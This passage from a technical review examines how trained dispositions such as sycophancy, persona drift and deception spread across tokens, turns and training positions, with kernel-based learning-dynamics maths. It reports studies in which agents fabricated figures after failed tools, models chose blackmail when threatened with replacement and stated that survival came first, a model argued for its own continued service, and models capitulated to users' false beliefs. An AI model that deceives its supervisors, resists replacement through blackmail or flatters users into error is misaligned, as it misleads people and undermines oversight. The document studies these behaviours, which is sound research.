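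How much post-training increases plain deference depends on the test. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) used prompts in which several invented experts endorsed a wrong answer. Llama 3.0 8B gave that answer 61% of the time as a base model and 96% after instruction tuning. In sycophantic answers, the words asserting the answer had more influence than the experts' credentials. Unlike the October study of training stages, this test did not exclude questions that the model would have got wrong anyway.

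Capitulation, in which a model drops its answer after an objection, is the better candidate for a change at a few tokens. The model has already answered, so it can decide whether to keep that answer at the start of its next reply, which is also where refusal can be decided. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* examines only the token that names the answer, and its models do not reason first. Resampling the same conversations from the base, fine-tuned and released versions of a reasoning model would show whether training changed the odds of capitulating at one sentence or shifted them slightly at many.

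## Which behaviours build up without a deciding token?

Flattery can build up across a reply. A model might call the question thoughtful, soften its one criticism and end with encouragement. Without any one of these, the reply would be only a little less flattering. Tone, hedging and warmth also come in degrees, so they can build up over a response or a conversation without any single token deciding the outcome.

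### Three kinds of build-up

In the simplest case, the model makes many small choices independently. It might have a 20% chance of praising the user in each sentence, whatever it wrote before, so a 20-sentence reply would contain four compliments on average. The invented model with the scattered phrase worked this way.

Instead, a single internal state that changes slowly during a conversation might bias every choice. Or earlier choices might influence later ones, because a model tends to continue in the style of what it has already written, so one compliment makes the next more likely.

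| Process | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Independent choices | Removing the early compliments leaves the rate of later ones unchanged |
| Slowly moving state | An internal measurement changes gradually, and resetting it lowers the later rate even though the earlier text stays the same |
| Feedback | Adding one compliment to a neutral reply raises the later rate |

A moving state and feedback from the model's own words can overlap, because a language model computes its internal state at each position from the text so far. A state can persist only if something in the user's or the model's text keeps producing it. An experimenter could separate the two by rewriting the model's earlier replies in a neutral tone and leaving the user's messages unchanged. The feedback should then disappear, while a state that the user's messages produce should survive.

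Such edits have to be plausible. In a scenario where models could blackmail someone, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the models' reasoning. Handwritten sentences hardly changed the outcome, but sentences the model had generated itself at that point, chosen for the intended meaning, changed it much more. An experimenter who inserted a handwritten compliment could therefore miss a real feedback effect.

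### No pivot, or pivots too small to see?

Resampling can rule out a large pivot much more easily than it can rule out every pivot. For a yes-or-no trait, the squared changes in its probability from one position to the next add up, on average, to the initial variance $v_0(1-v_0)$. If the trait starts at even odds, this total is 0.25. If 200 positions contribute equally, the typical change at each is $\sqrt{0.25/200}$, or about 0.035. With 100 completions from each position, the standard error of the difference between neighbouring positions is about 0.07, twice the size of the change. Reducing the error to half the size of the change would take 1,600 completions per position.

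A smooth curve from 100 completions would rule out a jump of 0.3, but it could not distinguish 200 equal steps from 30 steps of 0.09 with no change in between. As the number of completions grows, the largest measured step should level off at its true size if there is a pivot and keep shrinking if there isn't.

A yes-or-no label can also create pivots where the behaviour has none. Suppose a judge labels a ten-sentence reply as flattering if at least five sentences contain praise, and each sentence has an even chance of containing some. In about a quarter of replies, exactly four of the first nine sentences contain praise, so the tenth determines the label, even though praise there adds no more flattery than praise in any other sentence. For traits that come in degrees, it is better to measure how much of the trait is present than to use a yes-or-no label.

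### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) present the best-developed evidence for an internal state that moves during conversations. They used three chat models of 27 to 70 billion parameters and 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions to play each role, giving 1,200 responses per role. They discarded out-of-character responses and averaged the model's activations, the numbers that a layer of the network computes at each token, over the rest.

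The main direction along which the roles differed was similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other, close to the model's ordinary assistant character. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly as a difference between two averages:

$$a=\bar h_{\text{Assistant}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

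Here $\bar h_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and $\bar h_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the roles it fully adopted. Pushing activations away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human name or a life history. When Lu and colleagues pushed pretrained models towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants, so much of the axis probably comes from pretraining.

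To study drift, the researchers had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis in coding and writing help, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature and requests for a particular authorial voice were all associated with positions far from the Assistant end.

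The model seems to drift along the axis mostly because it responds to the latest user message and those messages drift, rather than because it has a persistent state that moves slowly. Lu and colleagues used the content of each user message to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis. The messages explained 53–77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If each message shifted a persistent state, it should predict the movement well. However, users also respond to the model's earlier replies, so the conversation history could still have an effect through their messages.

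A sharper test would send the same message after different conversation histories. One of their experiments comes close. The model first played a role while answering a harmless question, then received one of 440 harmful questions. The further its first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often its second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the role instructions were still in the context and could have caused both the distance and the harmful replies.

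Lu and colleagues also tested what happens when the model cannot drift. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position $\tau$ on the axis and corrects any activation $h$ that falls below it:

$$h\leftarrow h-a\,\min(\langle h,a\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

With $a$ scaled to length one, $\langle h,a\rangle$ is the activation's position on the axis. If $\tau$ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds $2a$ to the activation; if the position is 7, it changes nothing. Capping activations at several layers of two models cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that tell the model to play a harmful character. Scores on instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall.

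Capping also changed the outcome of conversations that had drifted. In one, a simulated user became convinced of a new theory of AI sentience, and the model called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, the model endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, the first model hedged and the second recognised the distress. So position on the axis influences behaviour. But they capped every token of every turn, so the replays cannot show whether the correction was needed throughout or only at one moment, which capping one turn at a time would show.

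Drift can also reverse. One model's position fell immediately after a prompt made it play an insider-trading broker, then recovered as the user asked for ordinary explanations. The model had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, but after the recovery it refused the next one about half the time.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found little sign of accumulation in coding agents. They copied 57 real working sessions at successive points and asked the model in each copy questions such as which programming language it liked best. A model in its usual assistant character tends to disclaim preferences, so naming a favourite suggests drift. Compared with meaningless text of the same length, the sessions produced a shift by the first of ten checkpoints, and the shift then declined slightly. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, and inserting one exchange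 of about 78 tokens restored the usual character. However, the average shift was small, and its size depended on which model judged the answers. Combining two of the judges gave a shift indistinguishable from zero.

### Averages can hide sudden turns

Someone who believes in pivotal tokens has a good reply to the drift curves. Like the token-swapping curves for maths problems, they are averages, here over up to 100 conversations, so they could be smooth even if every conversation turned suddenly. Suppose four conversations last five turns each, and a measure of drift runs from 0 to 100:

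| Turn | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each conversation switches from 0 to 100 in a single step, but the average rises evenly. Four conversations that each moved gradually through 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 would have the same average at every turn. The individual values distinguish the two cases, because at turn 3 the sudden conversations are split between 0 and 100, while the gradual ones are all at 50.

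Aligning conversations at their largest change would make even gradual drift look like a jump, because noise alone gives every conversation a largest change. An experimenter with repeated completions can avoid this by using half of them to find the change and the other half to measure its size.

The objection applies to the average curves in *The Assistant Axis*. Some of its case studies show a slow decline within a single conversation, but Lu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and each point averages all the tokens in a turn, so a sudden change within a reply would not show.

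This argument is weaker for the hint experiment by Macar and colleagues, because the gradual rise there usually appeared within single chains of reasoning. That rise could still consist of many steps of a few percentage points each.

### Sycophancy under repeated pressure

In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a persistent, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. A conversation ended when the model under test stated the user's false belief as a general truth. The table shows the share of 100 conversations that had ended this way by each turn, including the 2–8% in which the first reply already lacked the correct position.

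| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 96% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 85% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 53% | 65% |

On questions that assumed a stereotype, the same models gave in less often, in 20–62% of conversations by turn 25.

These totals would rise even if a model had the same small chance of giving in at every turn, so the increase does not show that pressure accumulates. The share of remaining conversations in which the model gives in is more informative. Claude Sonnet 5 gave in during 42% of conversations in the first five turns, 34% of those remaining in the next five, and 21% of those left in the five after that. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 51% in the first five turns to 86% in the next five. If pressure steadily wore down a model's resistance, this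 rate should rise, and only Gemini's clearly does. However, the questions on which a model is least firm drop out first, which could hide erosion on the others.

Tang and colleagues also scored how firmly each reply held the correct position, from 0 to 4. A drop in this score did not reliably predict that the model would give in. Claude Sonnet 5 weakened markedly at some point in all 26 conversations where it kept the correct position to the end. DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, still firmly denied at turn 9 that traffic lights weigh cars, but agreed at turn 12 that they do.

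Randomness in the model's word choices seems to matter little. DeepSeek gave in by turn 25 in 91–93% of conversations at four sampling temperatures, including zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and the result cannot depend on an unlucky draw. The simulated user's messages still varied, so a sudden change in the model's replies could come from what the user said. Replies weakened in 44.3% of turns with an emotional appeal and 20.0% of turns with a fallacious logical argument, but the simulated user chose when to use each, so timing may explain some of the difference.

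In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) used gentler conversations of five user messages and five replies. Eight models failed on sycophancy in 26.2–64.4% of scenarios, and 94% of the cited failures came after the first reply. Failures spread evenly over the five replies would already put 80% there, and most of the pressure also arrives later, so the 94% is limited evidence for their conclusion that sycophancy builds over turns.

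Their results report giving in to pressure (33% of scenarios on average) separately from disproportionate praise or blame (16%). The overall score reflects the worst turn of a conversation, so it cannot show whether praise builds up. The obvious test for flattery would be to count the compliments in every reply, but neither benchmark does this.

### Feedback from earlier text

Feedback is easiest to look for when models talk only to each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had each model debate copies of itself on 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The debates began alike but ended in a different region for each model, in a space that represents the meaning and style of text. The pattern was similar when the copies had no sides to defend.

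Ko and Geiping relate this to Anthropic's description of a "spiritual bliss" state, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy through mutual gratitude to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than the other's. The debates do not establish this kind of amplification, because a model with a fixed style would also move away from a shared opening as its own writing filled the conversation. However, when Ko and Geiping paired different models, each shifted its partner towards its own usual end state, and some had much more influence than others. Earlier text therefore affects later style, which amplification requires.

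A model's own earlier answer can also make it less likely to adopt a user's wrong claim. Islam and colleagues put the claim either in the original question or in a second message, after the model had answered correctly. They call the second arrangement multi-turn, although it involves only one challenge. The figures are the share of answers in which the model adopted the claim, averaged over five kinds of pressure.

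| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 17.0% | 23.6% |

Having already given the right answer made Grok much firmer, but Claude and Gemini less so. The effect also varied by subject, as the share of reasoning that showed sycophancy rose on yes-or-no questions about pathology images, from 76.4% to 95.7% for Claude and from 25.7% to 58.4% for Gemini, while the average across models fell on the other three sets of questions. Some of the difference may come from the second message, which asked the model to reconsider, and two turns are too few to show a build-up.

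### Honesty and self-preservation in agents

Agents carry out tasks over many steps, which gives a lie more time to develop. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents whose tools or files had failed often recorded that they had found nothing, then reported a specific figure as if they had found it. The paper describes the deception as escalating.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LH-Deception*, report "chains of deception" among 11 models that worked through 14 linked business tasks for a simulated supervisor. *DecepEval* (2026) describes an agent on an aviation-safety task that kept an earlier conclusion after learning that its basis was invalid, and attributes this partly to the agent's earlier commitments. That would be feedback, because an earlier statement would make it harder to tell the truth later. But both accounts are interpretations of finished trajectories. In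 *LH-Deception*, the judge sees the whole history before it labels any step, and knowing how a trajectory ends can make a series of unrelated lies look like a chain.

In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter agent tasks with missing files or broken tools, and marked the first step at which each run became visibly honest or deceptive. A detector trained on the agent's internal states before that step distinguished the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 89.4%. Leaving out the last seven steps before the decision made no real difference. Detectors applied from the start of each run had an average score of 51.2% at first, barely above chance, which rose to 80.0% after ten steps.

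Li and colleagues describe this as a gradually evolving process, but averaging could make a sudden change look gradual. The score combines many runs, and the detector also averages the internal states of all the steps so far. If a run's state changed completely at step 8, only three of the ten states in the average at step 10 would reflect it. Pushing the internal states towards honesty turned 56.0% of selected deceptive runs honest, so the states probably influence the outcome. However, some of those runs might have turned out honest on a second attempt without the push.

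No one seems to have resampled long tasks in which an agent lies from successive steps, so we don't know whether such a lie has a pivotal token. Researchers could test directly whether the first false report leads to later ones by replacing it with an honest report the agent might also have written, then letting the agent continue.

The closest test for self-preservation is the blackmail experiment by Macar and colleagues, in which a model threatened with replacement discovers compromising information. They took 20 reasoning chains from each of four models, all ending in blackmail, and resampled from every sentence. They also kept resampling until a sentence's content no longer reappeared later in the chain. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose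 blackmail, while sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

Macar and colleagues infer that the statements about survival are mostly rationalisations. The result does not rule out self-preservation as a disposition, which could affect which plans a model generates without appearing among its stated reasons. It also concerns a single decision, and nobody seems to have resampled longer trajectories, such as the eight-turn help-desk conversations in which a model kept recommending its own continued service. An experimenter could replace the model's first self-serving recommendation in those conversations with a neutral one and count the later replies in which the model still argued for its continued service.

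## How does an update at one position change predictions at all others?

A language model uses the same weights to compute its prediction at every position, so a trait that shows a little in every sentence does not need training in every sentence. The updated weights also produce the predictions at tokens whose loss was masked, so masking does not stop an update from spreading to them. This is one reason De la Fuente and Conmy's model could learn to box its answers even though they had masked the loss on the boxes.

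The empirical neural tangent kernel measures how far a push at one position carries to another. It takes only the chain rule to derive.

### The first-order rule

Let $z_m$ be the list of scores at position $m$, one for each token in the vocabulary, and $\pi_m$ the probabilities that softmax makes from them. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, works out the effect of one small step of supervised fine-tuning, which amounts to the following:

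1. Training on the token $y_l$ at position $l$ produces an error signal $g_l=\pi_l-e_{y_l}$, where $e_{y_l}$ is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all others.
2. Write $J_l=\partial z_l/\partial\theta$ for the table of how each parameter affects each score at $l$. The gradient for the parameters is $J_l^\top g_l$, so a step of size $\eta$ changes them by $\Delta\theta=-\eta J_l^\top g_l$.
3. The scores at position $m$ respond to the new parameters through their own table, $\Delta z_m\approx J_m\Delta\theta$.

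Putting these together gives

$$\Delta z_m\approx-\eta\,K_{m,l}\,g_l,\qquad K_{m,l}=J_mJ_l^\top$$

The kernel $K_{m,l}$ is a matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Its entry for tokens $i$ and $j$ gives how the score of $i$ at position $m$ changes when an update pushes on the score of $j$ at position $l$. The entry is large if the two scores depend on the same parameters in the same way. The two positions can be in the same response or in unrelated conversations.

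If the loss covers several positions, their effects add up:

$$\Delta z_m\approx-\eta\sum_l K_{m,l}\,g_l$$

Masking removes terms from this sum but doesn't restrict $m$, so the remaining terms still change the predictions at the masked positions. A masked token can also affect the update as context, because the prediction at $l$ depends on the vectors the model computed for earlier tokens, and the gradient passes back through those computations.

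Huang and colleagues substitute the kernel into their decomposition of a trait's change. The decomposition then becomes a double sum over the positions that supply an error signal and the positions where the trait can appear.

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the kernel between two positions has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers rarely compute it in full and instead measure parts of it or its effects.

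### The version for reinforcement learning

Tomihari's analysis, from January 2026, replaces the error signal with the policy gradient. For one prompt, and with $R$ as the reward of a whole response after the penalty for drifting from the original model, the rule becomes

$$\Delta z_m\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_l R\,K_{m,l}\,(e_{y_l}-\pi_l)$$

If $R$ is positive, the update at each position pushes up the probability of the token sampled there, and the kernel determines how that update changes predictions at all other positions.

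Tomihari then splits the kernel in two. The last step of a language model multiplies a feature vector $\phi_m$, which summarises the text so far, by a matrix $W$ with one row per token, so $z_m=W\phi_m$. Training can change $W$, or it can change the earlier layers that produce the features. With $\theta_\phi$ for the parameters of those earlier layers,

$$K_{m,l}=\langle\phi_m,\phi_l\rangle\,I+W\,\frac{\partial\phi_m}{\partial\theta_\phi}\left(\frac{\partial\phi_l}{\partial\theta_\phi}\right)^{\!\top}W^\top$$

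The first term, the representation part, is the inner product of the two feature vectors multiplied by the identity matrix $I$. Through this term, changing the score of "thoughtful" at one position affects only the score of "thoughtful" at the other. The second term, the gradient part, can link different words, so training on "thoughtful" might also raise the score of "insightful". If an update spreads something as general as flattery, rather than a favourite word, the gradient part presumably accounts for most of the effect.

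In an experiment designed for another purpose, Tomihari first trained only $W$, which leaves only the representation part. The reward barely improved after one epoch. Training the whole network afterwards improved it substantially. The first stage was short and used a very small learning rate, so this is only modest evidence that spreading individual words to other positions achieves little.

The representation part is large when feature vectors point in similar directions, and they often do. Across 500 prompts, the mean cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). The similarities varied much more in Qwen, where the lowest was 0.04, than in Pythia, where the lowest was 0.25. Tomihari measured them at the end of each prompt. Chat prompts all end with the same formatting tokens, which may make the vectors more alike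 there than in the middle of a reply, so the figures are weak evidence of how similar two positions in one response are.

Tomihari proves that if no two feature vectors have a negative inner product, the representation part of the update from a rewarded token favours that token in every context. The paper offers this as an explanation for why models become more confident, and less varied, under reinforcement learning. In the experiments, the spread of the first-token distribution fell steadily during training, and it was lower after training on high-reward data than on low-reward data. But something else must contribute to this difference, because the experiments used GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward and so doesn't produce more upward pushes from high-reward prompts than from low-reward ones.

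### A toy case

If two positions have feature vectors of the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.6, close to the measured averages, then a step that raises a token's score by 1 at the trained position raises the same token's score by 0.6 at the other, considering only the representation part. The second position might be in a conversation on another subject, with none of its tokens included in the loss.

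Suppose the trained position is the start of the reply to the quiz-writer who wrongly thinks the answer is Sydney, and the trained token is the first token of "You're right". After the update, the model is also more likely to start its reply that way when a user is wrong about the dose of a medicine. The update depends on the Sydney prompt only through its feature vector, and the effect is still 60% as large at the medicine prompt, which has a different vector.

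Now let training also lower the same token's score by 1 at the start of the reply about the medicine. Each step partly undoes the other:

| Position | Step at the quiz reply | Step at the medicine reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz reply | +1 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Medicine reply | +0.6 | −1 | −0.4 |
| A third reply, equally similar to both | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Making both steps 2.5 times as large would give +1 at the quiz reply, −1 at the medicine reply and still 0 at the third. The opposing updates confine the change to the two contexts that were trained on. The vectors share a common component, through which an update in one context affects all the others, and each also has a component of its own. Updates of opposite sign cancel along the common component and leave changes along the individual ones. How narrowly a model learns therefore depends partly on whether the training data include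 cases that produce opposing updates.

GRPO produces such opposition because the advantages in a group sum to zero. In the earlier example of two successful responses and six failures, if all eight contain the word "However" once, with the same probability and in similar contexts, the pushes on that word cancel at every other position. If only the two successes contain it, their pushes reinforce each other.

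The cancellation can also do harm. Ren describes how penalising a wrong answer can hold down the probability of a correct one, since the two often share steps. The remedy is to score the tokens of wrong answers by their influence on correct ones and exempt a harmful group from the penalty. This improved average performance on maths benchmarks in several Qwen2.5 models, so the effect at other positions was large enough to be worth correcting.

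### Why the spread may not show

A push that arrives through the kernel, like the uniform rise in scores discussed in the first section, can look like a few isolated changes in the output. If all other scores stay the same, the rise of 0.6 in the toy case takes a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.65, but from 0.99 only to 0.994. At most positions in ordinary text, one token is already nearly certain, so a rise of this size would barely change the probabilities there. The sparse differences reported in *Sparse but Critical* could therefore come from an update that shifted scores everywhere or from one that shifted them at only a few positions.

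Confident positions also learn little from direct training. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives the first-order change in a sampled token's probability from its own policy-gradient step. Treating the kernel from a position to itself as the identity matrix, and writing $A$ for the advantage, the change is

$$\Delta\pi(y)\approx\eta A\,\pi(y)\Big[(1-\pi(y))^2+\sum_{j\ne y}\pi(j)^2\Big]$$

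If the token already has probability $1-\epsilon$, the bracket is at most $2\epsilon^2$. One factor of $\epsilon$ comes from the error signal, which is small because the prediction was nearly right. The other comes from the softmax, whose output barely changes when the probability is this high. For an update from an uncertain position, the error signal is not small, so only the softmax factor applies.

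Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the favoured one has a probability of 0.99 at some position. A direct step there with $A=1$ changes that probability by about $0.0002\,\eta$. An equal step on the same token at another position, where the two tokens are equally likely and the feature similarity is 0.6, changes the probability at the first position by about $0.006\,\eta$, 30 times as much. The prediction at a confident position can therefore depend more on training elsewhere than on training there, and masking the loss at such a position makes little difference.

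### How far updates reach

Ren tested the rule on supervised fine-tuning by training small models on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers and tracking the probability of other answers to 500 of those prompts. Rephrasings of the trained answer, which the models never trained on, became more likely at first and less likely later. Ungrammatical responses became less likely throughout. Ren attributes this to two effects. Training on an answer pushes up the probability of similar answers, but it also pushes down the probability of all answers it does not favour, because probabilities must add up to one. As the model learns the trained answer, its error signal shrinks and the second effect outweighs the first.

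The model's probability of giving the answer to training question B when asked training question A kept rising throughout training. The probability of preferred answers from outside the training set rose and then fell, so the steady rise cannot come only from learning the general style of the data. It is consistent with learning spreading from one prompt to another, because the model trains repeatedly on that answer under question B, and the shared weights make it more likely under question A. Ren hypothesizes that some hallucinations arise this way.

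Reinforcement learning also has measurable effects outside the training batch, and learning to solve some problems can make correct solutions to others harder to find. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) had base models write four solutions to each training problem, then tracked the probabilities of those solutions while the models trained on maths. On average, the base models' correct solutions became less likely. Accuracy on a single attempt improved, but after about 300 steps the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model when each had 256 attempts.

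The most direct evidence about distance for a disposition comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, published in August 2026. Li, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, then tested the models on 822 unrelated prompts, chosen because a model could plausibly answer them in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured the cosine distance between the original model's internal activations and the average activation on the training prompts. A judge model scored how evil the fine-tuned model's answer was, from 0 to 100.

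After fine-tuning, answers were less evil the further the prompt was from the training data. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. So the original model's activations predicted where the misalignment would appear. One would expect this from the kernel, although Li and colleagues measured distance in the middle layers, while Tomihari's formula uses the final features.

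The correlation is probably weaker for single prompts than for the averages, because averaging groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances smooths out much of the variation. The reported result also comes from the layer where it was strongest, though many other layers showed the same pattern. Open-endedness could explain part of the correlation for the three advice datasets, since open-ended prompts leave more room for an evil answer and also tended to be closer to those datasets. Open-ended prompts were not closer to the insecure-code dataset, but the correlation still appeared there.

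Changing the distance directly is a better test, and one experiment approximates it. Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as short computer functions that returned the same bad recommendations, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Training data in code format caused on average 52.5% less misalignment on ordinary questions than the same content in advice format. Changing the format changes more than the distance, but the result is hard to explain if the model learns only from the content.

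They also found that a model instructed in its prompt to play an evil character shows no trend with distance, and concluded that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the prompt instruction is present for every question, whereas fine-tuning might install a character that some questions evoke more strongly than others. The result does count against the idea that fine-tuning makes the model equally malicious on every question.

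### One direction per weight matrix

The effect of an update at one position on the weights is easiest to see in the final matrix $W$. A step at position $l$ adds the rank-one matrix $-\eta\,g_l\phi_l^\top$ to $W$. Multiplying any feature vector by this matrix gives a multiple of $g_l$. For the feature vector $\phi_m$ at position $m$, the multiple is proportional to $\langle\phi_l,\phi_m\rangle$, which is the representation part of the kernel. Training at thousands of positions adds thousands of such matrices, and their sum could map different feature vectors to many different directions.

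After reinforcement learning, a single direction per matrix seems to be enough. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted each weight matrix of a base model from its trained counterpart, kept only the largest rank-one component of the difference, rescaled it to the size of the full difference and added it to the base model. The resulting models reached 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tasks, on average. With $u$ and $v$ for the component's two unit vectors and $c$ for its size, the change to a matrix's output for an input $h$ is

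$$\Delta(h)=c\,u\,\langle v,h\rangle$$

The update adds the same vector $u$ at every position, in an amount that depends on how well the input there matches $v$. A disposition that worked like this would resemble the shared internal state described by the rival account in the first section. However, the rank of an update does not show how many positions produced it, because a rank-one change can come from one position or from 10,000 positions that all push the weights in the same direction.

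The 99% figure comes from an experiment that amplified the update's largest component. In one of the main reinforcement-learning runs, this component made up about 19% of the size of the full update, so the rescaling multiplied it by about five. The experiment therefore shows that one direction is sufficient when amplified, but not that the rest of the update had no effect. Some of the other large components improved accuracy when Cai and colleagues tested them alone.

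They report that supervised fine-tuning lacks this property, because the rank-one version of a fine-tuned model reached only 2.5% of the full model's accuracy on a set of maths problems. But the rank-one component made up under 8% of that model's update, which implies that rescaling amplified it about 13 times, and the update was already far larger than the one from reinforcement learning. The same base model solved 62% of these problems after only a twentieth of its reinforcement learning, so a score near zero suggests that the amplified component broke the model. The contrast may therefore be partly due to the rescaling.

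The visible effects of the rank-one change appeared mostly near the start of the response. When the base model continued from the first 20 tokens written by the rank-one model, its accuracy approached the fully trained model's. Sinii and colleagues found something similar with their single added vector. In both cases, training changed the computation at every position, but much of the benefit came through a few early tokens.

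Cai and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play a simple form of poker against itself. Its accuracy on maths problems rose from 45% early in training to 77% at the end, and the rank-one version also scored 77%. Some of that rise may come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form, but training on poker still affected results on a very different task. They did not test sycophancy, honesty or any other disposition.

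### Where the rule breaks down

The rule describes one small step. It ignores terms proportional to $\eta^2$, which are negligible for a single update at typical learning rates but can accumulate over thousands of updates. It also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most developers use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter separately and so changes how strongly two positions are linked. Tomihari's experiments also used Adam.

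Applying the rule to a whole training run requires an assumption about how the kernel changes. Ren assumes only that the ranking of influences stays fairly stable, so that a position strongly affected by an update early on remains among the strongly affected ones. In a small network learning to recognise handwritten digits, the ranking shifted for about the first 30 passes through the data and then held steady, even as the sizes of the influences changed a lot. Huang and colleagues make the same assumption for language models and cite support for it from short supervised fine-tuning runs.

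Influences between positions may be less stable in reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues found that the effect of each update on solutions outside the batch grew during training. The ranking of influences could still be stable, since they could all grow together, but a kernel measured at the start would underestimate how far updates spread later. Over pretraining, even the direction of an influence can change. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) used a related measure on the Pythia models and found that the influence between opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, reversed early in training as the models learned to tell them apart.

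Most of the direct tests used small models. Ren's language models and the two in which Tomihari measured feature similarity had at most 3 billion parameters. The work on emergent misalignment and rank-one updates includes models with up to 32 billion, but it measures the effects of training, not the kernel. Larger models may separate contexts more sharply, which would make an update affect fewer of them, or they may represent traits such as deference more abstractly, which would make it affect more.

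## Does the trained disposition show inside the model before it shows in the text?

Training can change a model's internal state even on text where its next-token probabilities barely move, so researchers can look for a disposition before the model has written anything, or at a stage of training when its answers still seem normal. They usually find some internal change, but they have a harder time showing that the change is the disposition, that the model's answers depend on it, and that it is present at more than a few token positions.

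### How researchers measure an internal change

To look for a trait inside a model, researchers first need a trait direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* adapts a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, under the name "persona vectors":

1. Prompt the model to show the trait, such as agreeing with users whether or not they are right, and then prompt it to show the opposite.
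2. Have a judge model discard answers that are incoherent or that don't show what the prompt asked for.
3. Average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of each remaining answer, and then over the answers.
4. Subtract the average for the opposite from the average for the trait. The result is the trait direction $v$.

To find out what training changed, they run the original and trained models on the same text and project the difference onto that direction. At position $t$, with activations $h_t$, this gives

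$$\Delta s_t=\frac{\langle h_t^{\text{trained}}-h_t^{\text{original}},\,v\rangle}{\|v\|}$$

Both models process the same text, so any difference in their activations comes from the weights. A positive value means training moved the activation towards the trait. To test whether the direction can cause the behaviour, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of $v$ to its activations as it generates text.

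In OLMo-3 7B, directions that appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining still steer the finished model, although their cosine similarity with their final versions was only about 0.3. Later training may therefore only change how strongly a model activates a direction it already has. Successful steering is also a lenient test, since a direction can work without closely matching the one the finished model uses.

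### Traces in unrelated text

The clearest internal changes come from narrow fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared 33 fine-tuned models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, with their originals. Some had learned false facts, some had learned to give bad medical or financial advice, and one had learned a preference for cats. It ran each pair of models on 10,000 random texts, mostly unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations across the texts at each of the first five tokens.

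The researchers interpreted such a difference by inserting it into the model while it processed a short prompt that makes models repeat a token, then recording which tokens became most likely. At the most informative position, 20–80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Steering with the difference at every position produced text that resembled the training data. For example, the steered finance model promoted high-growth stocks when asked for a joke.

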